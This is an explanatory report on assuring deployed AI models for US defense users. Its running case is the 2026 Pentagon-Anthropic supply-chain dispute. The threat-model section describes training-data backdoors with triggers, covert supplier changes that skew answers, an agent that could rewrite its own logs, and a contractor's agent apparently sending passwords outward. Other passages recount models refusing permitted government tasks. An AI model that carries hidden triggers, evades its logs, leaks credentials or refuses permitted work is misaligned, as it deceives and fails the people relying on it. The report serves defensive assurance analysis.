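# How defense customers can trust an AI model in service: model identity, output provenance and infrastructure integrity

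## How an AI model reaches a defense user, and what can change on the way

US defense and intelligence agencies have used large language models since 2024. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and write answers, summaries or computer code on request. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which government documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, buys these companies' software, which it did not write, cannot fully inspect and in some cases does not operate.

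A military in that position wants to know that the model in service is the one its testers evaluated, and that the text on a user's screen is what the model produced. It also wants to know that the computers running the model and the process for installing new versions do not leak data or carry hidden changes.

DoD came to depend on these products quickly. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a defense software company, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). In July 2025 DoD signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on its classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). After a dispute over usage limits that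 ended up in court, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 2026, according to an estimate by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Suppliers, deployment methods and security levels also differ between DoD workspaces, according to Vincent, so there is no single route from laboratory to user.

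### Weights, inference and the serving stack

The core of a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well.

Inference means running the model after training. The software splits a user's request into short pieces of text, called tokens, turns them into numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so answers to the same question can be worded differently even when the weights are the same. That makes it hard to tell from a handful of answers whether somebody has swapped the model.

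Nobody can predict how a model will behave in every case by reading its weights, so testers have to run it. Their findings apply to one model version, meaning one fixed set of weights with its configuration. The serving stack around the weights is all the hardware, software, settings and filters that turn a user's prompt into a displayed answer. A change to the model version or the serving stack can alter what the user reads.

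### From the laboratory to the analyst

This example uses an invented laboratory, Tern, and its model version, Tern 4.1. The user is an analyst at a naval headquarters who works on a classified network. She wants to know which of forty merchant ships switched off their position transmitters last week.

A defense model can differ from the public one before it leaves the laboratory, because suppliers often train separate versions for government work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, claimed that his company, Anthropic, was the first to supply custom models to national security customers. DoD has used one such family, Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's contract papers mention "OpenAI Mission Models".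 The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed that one document defined these as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and DoD both say that this wording comes from a draft and that no contract in force contains it. The signed version of February 2026 keeps the Mission Models heading, but the text beneath it is blacked out, so an outsider cannot tell how far these models differ from the public product.

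Extra training alters the weights, so Tern 4.1 Gov is a different model version from the public Tern 4.1. Evaluation results for one carry over only partly to the other.

The next change may be in the number format. If Tern 4.1 Gov has 400 billion weights of 16 bits (two bytes) each, the file is 800 gigabytes. A host that is short of memory may round every weight to 4 bits, a process called quantization, which shrinks the file to 200 gigabytes. Each weight then has only 16 possible values. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they are about 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.68 becomes 0.733. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, and the same weight becomes 0.678. Schemes used in practice reduce the error by scaling the range for each small block of weights, so the loss in quality is often slight. Still, nearly all of the 400 billion weights differ from those in the 16-bit file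 that the DoD team tested.

Tern then delivers the file to its host, which may be a cloud provider with classified data centers or a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main government contract and hires others under it. Palantir, for example, hosted Claude on classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models". The security reviews before a replacement goes in, and the work of reconnecting everything built around the old model, take far longer. The quick swap is convenient for the host, but it also means a different file could replace Tern 4.1 Gov in minutes, on purpose or by accident.

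Where the host may run the model depends on the sensitivity of the data. DoD grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL). According to the glossary of the cloud company Akamai, IL2 covers information approved for public release, IL4 covers controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret), IL5 adds national security systems, and IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. DoD also uses the term IL7, which covers top secret work according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, although Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* lists only four tiers in DoD's current requirements for cloud providers. The main classified networks, SIPRNet for secret and JWICS for top secret material, are air-gapped. They can't be reached from the internet, and new files must arrive on physical media or through a controlled transfer point. To approve a cloud service,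 the Defense Information Systems Agency first gives a provider that meets the requirements a provisional authorization, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains. The DoD organization that wants to use the service then needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the system's remaining risk.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model, and only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. The model goes through a lighter procedure: a cybersecurity team gathers evidence on its source, training background, software scans and test results, and adds it to the host system's file. Adding a model to a system that already has approval "will typically not require a new system authorization", though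 the responsible official can insist on one, and a change in risk should lead to one. Tern 4.2 Gov could therefore replace Tern 4.1 Gov after an assessment alone. How much protection that gives depends on how thorough the assessors are, and DoD concedes in the guide that no single standard of sufficient evidence exists yet.

Once the weights are on the classified side, the host decides how they run. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the maximum length of an answer. It also writes the system prompt, the text that the software places before every request. Adding one line to that prompt, such as an instruction to keep answers under 150 words and leave out speculation, would change every reply the analyst gets without changing any of the weights.

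Tern 4.1 Gov's training didn't cover last week's shipping, so the application searches a database for relevant reports and pastes them into the prompt. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, works the same way. It draws on a curated store of approved guidance, as MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes. The offline search in ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's product for DoD, also takes in new information over time, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. Whoever maintains such a store can change the answers without changing the model, and one false position report for one of the forty ships would be enough to mislead the analyst.

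Retrieval affects secrecy too. MeriTalk also reports a warning from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom that a model can combine maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans into an assessment of which units are vulnerable, even if each source is properly protected and none contains such an assessment. DoD recommends in its guide that system owners review outputs, partly for this reason, and consider whether a system belongs at a higher Impact Level.

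Many hosts then filter prompts or answers with classifiers, smaller programs that score them for signs of misuse. On the commercial version of Claude, these classifiers can intervene. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the filter on Claude Gov only records a risk score and cannot alter the model's behavior. If Tern's filter can intervene and one of the forty ships carries industrial chemicals, the analyst may receive a refusal that the model didn't write.

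The last step is display, where the application may shorten the answer, reformat it or attach links to sources. People then pass it on. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* relays a BBC account in which former officials and contractors said that analysts using the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that organizes DoD's intelligence data, fed satellite images and drone footage to language models and sent the summaries up the chain of command. A commander two steps up may have no way to learn which model wrote a summary or which images it was based on.

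### Who runs the model after delivery

Tern can sell its model in two ways. In one, it hands over a copy and has no further access. Claude Gov worked this way. DoD reached it through partner platforms, and Anthropic could not access the model once it was running in a national security system, or see the risk scores. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but this was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce.

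When a developer hands over a copy of its model, a contractor or cloud provider may hold it instead of DoD, and DoD has said little about who holds what. After the July 2025 contracts, Jack Shanahan, a former head of DoD's AI work, told DefenseScoop he would have liked to know whether the four suppliers had provided their raw weights. DoD has since added companies that offer openly published models, which a buyer can run without dealing with the developer.

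Alternatively, the supplier can run part of the serving stack itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal, describes a cloud-only deployment with "a safety stack that we run". OpenAI says that it will run and update the classifiers and will have cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop". It rules out edge devices, meaning computers in the field, because it says they could power autonomous weapons. The company argues that this arrangement protects its limits on use better than a usage policy does, because it can check whether the customer respects them. Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The public copy of the contract is heavily redacted, and the post does not explain how updates would cross an air gap.

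If Tern hands over a copy, it cannot alter what the analyst sees or repair a fault until DoD accepts another delivery. Meanwhile, only the host can make changes. If Tern runs the filters, it can fix a fault the same day, but it can also use that access to change the analyst's answers without a new model version. The access a supplier uses to check on its customer is therefore also a risk to the customer.

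### Three assurances that can fail separately

Model identity is the assurance that the model version in service is the one that testers evaluated. Suppose a technician at the host, choosing from a catalogue of files, loads the public Tern 4.1 instead of the government version. The system logs the public version's name correctly, the analyst sees exactly what that model produced, and nothing leaks, but the testers evaluated the government version. Checks on files and hardware can catch such a swap if somebody runs them.

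Something similar happened at a civilian agency in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Claude, although a tailored government version existed, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court saw nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the model's limits malicious or even negligent.

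Output provenance is evidence that a particular model version produced an output from a particular input and that nobody altered the output afterwards. Suppose the right version is running, but the display uses an approved, documented template that cuts every answer at 1,200 characters. Tern 4.1 Gov's answer lists three ships and ends with a warning that the gap for one of them may be a satellite fault. The template removes the warning. The systems are working as designed, but the analyst reports three suspicious ships when the original answer marked one as doubtful.

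Infrastructure integrity means that the serving systems and the release pipeline (the steps by which a new model version or new serving software is built, approved and installed) cannot leak data or carry hidden changes. It can fail even when the correct model is running and every answer reaches the screen intact. For example, a maintenance tool might copy each prompt to a server that a repair firm's staff can read, and they would learn which forty ships the navy is watching. Data could also leak less obviously, through a path that nobody meant to carry information. A thief who had stolen the secret key that Tern uses to sign its releases could supply the next version, though today's answers would look normal.

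### Who or what might cause a failure

The CDC case was an ordinary mix-up, and DoD's guide lists configuration error among the threats to models in operation. Mistakes can happen without a motive or special access, so a safeguard designed only to catch attackers will miss some of them.

Subcontractors increase the number of people who can make such changes. In October 2026 *WIRED* reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal AI coding agent to a DoD production environment on NIPRNet, its unclassified network. The agent ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and DoD declined to comment, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. No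 public evidence shows that the agent reached a classified network. An insider who meant harm, whether at Tern, the host or DoD, would have the same kind of access and would take more care to hide their activity.

A foreign intelligence service might start much earlier. DoD's guide lists poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products among the risks of acquiring an AI system. An agent could plant text that ends up in Tern's training data and gives the model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on a particular trigger. The backdoor would then be in the weights before the evaluation begins, so the file in service would match the evaluated file exactly and pass a check of model identity.

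The model itself also belongs on the list. Neither side in the Anthropic lawsuit disputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The potential harm depends on what the model can access. Lauren Kahn, a former DoD official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that DoD was using Claude much like a chatbot, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. A model used that way can mislead an analyst but can't rewrite its own logs. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might be able to. DoD says that users of GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the platform's first five months.

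The last party to consider is the supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told a court that DoD feared Anthropic would disagree with a military operation and "manipulate the software". Whether or not that fear was reasonable in Anthropic's case, a supplier could make such a change. Tern trains the weights, so it could build a change into any version it delivers. If it also runs the filters, it could change those between deliveries.

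## The view that assurance depends on the supplier's conduct

DoD officials start from that last possibility and conclude that a buyer must be able to rely on the supplier itself. They acted on this argument in 2026 by excluding Anthropic from the military's supply chain, and a federal appeals court accepted their reasoning in September.

### Why a buyer might have to rely on the maker

With ordinary software, a military customer can ask for the source code and pay engineers to read it. Engineers cannot read a model's weights that way. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

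Testing fills part of the gap, but it covers one version at a time. Suppose DoD spends three months testing Tern 4.1 Gov and is satisfied. Four months later, Tern delivers 4.2 Gov, with new training data and new instructions about which requests to decline. DoD can keep using 4.1 Gov, but probably not for long if its rivals keep upgrading their models. When it switches, much of what it knows about 4.2 Gov will have come from Tern.

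So it matters what sort of company Tern is. A supplier that reserves the right to refuse certain uses has a reason to want its model not to work in some foreseeable situation, even if it wishes the military no harm. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argued that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access can create an operational risk without any intent to sabotage. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for lawyers for both sides to agree on what a clause means.

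Supporters of this view also argue that Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and that the officials who give the orders answer to an elected president. A company that adds its own limits, they say, puts its judgment above theirs. Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are in sensitive systems. After the September ruling, Michael wrote in a post that troops could now rest easier because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On this view, a supplier should accept every lawful use or stay out of military systems.

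The point about authority concerns who decides, so it would apply equally to a model that DoD could inspect completely. The points about unreadable weights and new versions concern what a buyer can know. DoD's case doesn't separate these two issues, and much of the evidence supports its position on only one of them.

### From a contract clause to a removal order

DoD first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system would identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it are met and launch the weapon, all without a person. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government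 And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, the company kept these two because it considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

On January 9, 2026, DoD made the demand general policy with a memorandum that called for "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. That month, a disagreement arose over whether Anthropic's restrictions covered a sensitive operation overseas. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

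Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the appeals court's account of the talks, which ended within a week. On February 24 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company and accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

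On March 3 Hegseth made the formal finding under 41 U.S.C. 4713, a procurement statute. DoD also designated Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. 3252, and that designation became the subject of a separate case in California. DoD's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in DoD work, according to the National Law Review.

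The 180 days ran out around the start of September, when, by Michael's own estimate, about a tenth of the classified work still had to move. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked him whether DoD was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he answered, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not say that the removal was complete. Michael also claimed in the interview that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. This seems inconsistent with the court record, since RedState's report on the ruling lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic permits, along with foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

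### From live access to the next update

Michael had supplied the technical reasoning on March 2, the day before the formal finding. His four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic could manipulate the model or disable it during operations, and that the model could carry hidden biases or drift in its behavior. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the memorandum as the government's whole rationale and called the administrative record "slim".

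These dangers require different kinds of access. To disable a model during an operation, a supplier needs a live connection to it or a trigger planted beforehand that somebody can set off. Hidden biases require no connection after delivery. Tern could train 4.2 Gov to rate reports from one region as slightly less credible, then deliver it through the normal channel. Drift can occur without ill will, since each round of training shifts a model's behavior in ways its makers did not plan.

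DoD's lawyers first argued that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use. They could not sustain this argument because Anthropic had no live access to Claude Gov. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page lists a government letter of May 12, a week before the hearing, that updates statements in its brief and in a declaration, but the entry does not give the changes. By the time of the September ruling, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

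The fallback argument is that Anthropic, which trains the model and offers updates, could put something unwanted into a future version. This argument is better because it holds even when Anthropic has no live access to the model, as with a copy on an air-gapped network. It is also much more modest, because DoD has to accept and install an update before the update can do any harm, and can test it first or decline it.

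The fallback also changes how DoD's own conduct looks. The department continued to use Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and it wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while contractors had to stop using it. Anthropic told the court that this was a contradiction. Using Claude in a war would have been reckless if DoD feared that Anthropic could switch it off, but sensible if DoD feared only the next version. If only the next version was a threat, though, it is harder to see why the danger was too urgent for the usual notice.

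### What the D.C. Circuit decided

Anthropic challenged the March 3 finding in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that may review such findings. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the finding while the case continued, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing DoD's supply of AI during a war. The court held a hearing on May 19. DoD meanwhile reconsidered its decision and kept it. On September 25 the court ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

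Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for information technology. The agency head must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the agency can act first and hear the supplier afterwards if there is an urgent national security interest, an exception that Hegseth used.

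The case depended on the definition of supply chain risk, which has two parts, an act and an effect. The act is that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design, operation, maintenance or another stage of its life. The effect is to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it.

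Anthropic argued that a general word at the end of a list should be read in light of the words before it, so "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", should mean something hostile or underhand. The majority read the word neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control" (quoted in Anthropic's petition). The text alone gives this reading some support, since "extract data", in the same list, describes an act without a motive.

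The opinion applies that definition to the restrictions Anthropic builds into its model. Anthropic has disabled some tasks outright, such as help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic therefore designs the model to decline certain work, and a refusal denies the user a function. Because the company does this openly, Katsas did not regard it as a risk in the ordinary sense but called it a "certainty", according to RedState.

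The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges used the same distinction to reconcile their ruling with the California one, which went the other way in August. They agreed that section 3252 implies hostility because it concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that section 4713 required subversion or deception too.

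The judges also needed evidence that the danger to DoD was real, and they relied mainly on two pieces. The first was that, according to the opinion, Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The second piece of evidence was the dispute over the overseas operation, which the majority said had left DoD uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

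Katsas wrote, in a passage MeriTalk quotes, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so DoD could reasonably worry that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The fear he upheld is that Anthropic would train the model to refuse tasks that DoD, on its own reading of the contract, considers authorized. The problem would hardly arise if both sides read the relevant clause the same way.

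Anthropic also argued that DoD could have ended its contract or restricted particular uses. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system in which Claude was running. It rejected the claim that DoD was punishing the company for its views on AI safety, because DoD had tolerated those views throughout 2024 and 2025, awarded the company a contract, and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. The California judge found instead that DoD wanted to make a public example of the company.

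The ruling is weaker evidence about the technology than its outcome suggests. The judges asked whether Hegseth had enough support for his conclusion and whether the statute covered it. They did not find that Anthropic had planted anything in a model or was likely to. A court that defers to the defense secretary during a war can uphold a finding that independent engineers would consider weak.

### Declared limits and hidden changes

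Suppose Tern tells DoD that 4.2 Gov will not choose targets without a human decision. Testers can write 500 prompts around that limit to see where the refusals begin, and planners can give targeting to another system. Now suppose Tern secretly trains 4.2 Gov to undercount one shipping company's ships. The analyst gets fluent, confident answers and reports 37 vessels when there are 40. Assurance is supposed to prevent false beliefs like this one, and the declared limit creates none because DoD knows which function it lacks. By that measure, a declared limit is a gap in the product. A customer who needs the function should buy something else, but the limit is not evidence that the supplier would deceive anyone.

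DoD's best reply is to point to the refusals in the record. As reported, none of them obviously involves autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses Anthropic restricts. Claude sometimes declined to summarize an intercepted message about an attack, a task that someone who had read those restrictions would have expected it to do. Training a model to avoid harm can make it refuse related tasks that nobody meant to exclude, so a customer may not be able to predict every refusal from the supplier's stated restrictions.

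Still, a user sees a refusal at once and can complain and turn to another tool. Complaints are presumably how these cases reached Anthropic and got fixed. This makes a large difference to an analyst at a desk but very little to a missile defense system with seconds to act, where the majority's worry has real force. But Anthropic had openly ruled out use in fully autonomous defense systems, so a planner would have had no reason to put Claude in one. The harder cases are in between, where a person nominally approves each shot or the two sides read "autonomous" differently. The quarrel over the January operation suggests that such cases occur.

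The remedy DoD chose, an "all lawful uses" clause, does little about any of this. Signing the clause doesn't change a model's weights or any refusals it learned in training. The clause turns away companies that state their objections, but it doesn't detect a supplier with bad intentions, since a company that planned to tamper with an update would sign without complaint.

DoD could answer that it screens people in much the same way. Investigators may deny a security clearance over heavy debts or close foreign ties, without proof of disloyalty, because a conflict of interest is reason enough for caution. A supplier that has publicly objected to some military uses has something like a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair up to a point, but clearance investigators examine every applicant, including those who agree to everything, and a contract clause does not replace that examination.

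A supplier's good faith also does not protect the customer from outside attackers or a host's mistakes, and the supplier could change owners or policies while its models remain in service.

### Whether any closed model would pass

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their leading models as closed models, meaning they keep the weights private and sell access or controlled copies. All three also train their models to refuse some requests, so all three manipulate their products if such training counts as manipulation. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

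Lawyers for contractors have noted how broad this reading is. The National Law Review observes that it would cover a subscription software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying, or any developer that can push an update. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether it would also cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection. The majority would presumably answer that the statute permits exclusion without requiring it, and that the agency head must also find the step necessary. But because a "clean break" has been accepted as a reason to skip milder measures, those conditions may do little to restrain a determined secretary.

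DoD has not treated all closed models alike, and it evidently sorts suppliers by the terms they accept. By May 1 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. OpenAI, which says that it runs its own filters, would have more power to interfere with a deployed system than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. If DoD excluded suppliers for their ability to manipulate a model, OpenAI would be a more obvious candidate than Anthropic.

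So DoD could use the argument to exclude any closed model, though the argument would not exclude all of them. It offers no way to tell which models are sound, and to determine that, officials need facts about the particular files, updates and people involved.

### Further review

On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's main complaint, that the majority had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority, for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

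The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December 2026 the court had not announced a decision. The designation remains in force, and contractors still may not use Claude in their work for DoD.

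## The view that a frozen, tested copy is assurance enough

Anthropic's case rests on what happens to a model after delivery. Once the weights are on a disk that the military or its contractor controls, with no connection back to the company, Anthropic's opinion of a war cannot alter the weights.

Suppose the naval headquarters installed Tern 4.1 Gov in March after three months of tests, and in June Tern's chief executive goes on television and calls a blockade illegal. The next morning the analyst's copy has the same weights as before the broadcast. To change the answers she gets, Tern would have to deliver another file, which the navy can test, refuse or leave uninstalled for a year. The same holds if a hostile investor buys Tern or if Tern rewrites its usage policy, and no contract clause could guarantee this. On this view, a military can buy from people it distrusts, provided it controls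 how new files enter its systems.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, Anthropic says it has never disputed that DoD may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. It objects that DoD bypassed the ordinary purchasing rules and used a law aimed at saboteurs.

### How Claude Gov was deployed

Most of the public evidence for this view comes from a written court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, in the company's second lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out its main points in her order in the case on August 27, 2026.

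According to Ramasamy, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to DoD or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot change the deployed copy, shut it down, or read the prompts that DoD's users type. The filter that scores those prompts for risk also sends Anthropic no information, though it is the one component that looks like supervision by the supplier.

Ramasamy also explained that to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas a maker of ordinary software can patch a few lines of a program. Before the new model goes into use, cloud providers and DoD run security tests and their own evaluations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of baseline models and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, and only responds to DoD's feedback and requests.

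A "new model" may behave almost exactly like its predecessor, because developers often make a new version by training an existing one a little further. The navy would know that Tern had sent a different file, and it could compare the two files number by number to find where they differ, but it could not learn from that comparison what effect the differences have.

DoD had also examined Anthropic itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, spent 18 months reviewing the company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for cloud work up to IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. Those reviews covered a company and a cloud service more than a set of weights, and they don't show that Claude Gov was free of hidden behavior. But DoD had examined this supplier closely while the two usage restrictions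 were already in force, and it had raised no supply chain concern before March 2026.

DoD's account moved closer to Ramasamy's within a week. On March 17 Michael, the under secretary, told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he discussed only model updates. The government later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and said the danger was model poisoning, meaning tampering with a version before delivery.

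### Judge Lin's reading of section 3252

Lin had to decide whether this remaining danger met the definition in 10 U.S.C. 3252, the older of the two statutes DoD had used. Congress passed that law in 2010, worried that a globalized electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. Under its definition, the risk has to come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. DoD's first instructions for applying the law, in 2012, described the attackers as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

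Lin concluded that the definition covers covert acts and hacks, not a public position on contract terms. Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition. On Lin's reading, a veto that the supplier announces, negotiates over and writes into a contract is the opposite of subversion. She added that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary of the United States by asking questions or being stubborn about terms.

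The remaining argument was that an openly stubborn company might turn to sabotage. The government cited Anthropic's statements in the press and the overseas operation in January, but the record was thin. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that works for DoD, and the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told DoD, before the department took any action, that the company had no objection. Lin wrote that the government had not explained why that episode would lead it to fear poisoned models.

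The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, so the technology could not explain why DoD had singled out one company. A second admission does more damage to DoD's wider position. DoD's lawyers said in a filing, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that whatever DoD's contractual rights, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin inferred that signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have spared Anthropic the designation. If she is right, even DoD's lawyers did not treat the clause as a safeguard against hidden changes.

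Like section 4713, section 3252 requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth stated that none was reasonably available, but Lin found no discussion supporting this in the record, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees contained none either. DoD's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved the task to his office, but DoD had not changed the regulation.

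Ramasamy's account implies that DoD could have taken an obvious milder measure by keeping the Claude version it had tested and declining the next one while it looked for another supplier. DoD did not dispute that it decides when a new Claude model goes into service, and Lin thought this also left DoD no excuse for acting without notice. She thought DoD's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could have cleared up if asked. The D.C. Circuit, considering the other designation, was satisfied that DoD had notified the company promptly afterwards and given it a fair chance to object.

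She also doubted that DoD believed in the danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The week before, Hegseth had talked of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. These facts are strong evidence about motive, but they have little to do with whether a frozen copy is safe, since an official can act in bad faith about a real risk.

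Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's broader order barring anyone who does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorized that order. Lin also found that DoD had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process. DoD can still stop using Claude in the ordinary way, and the ruling does not affect the exclusion under section 4713.

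### Judge Henderson's dissent and the outside briefs

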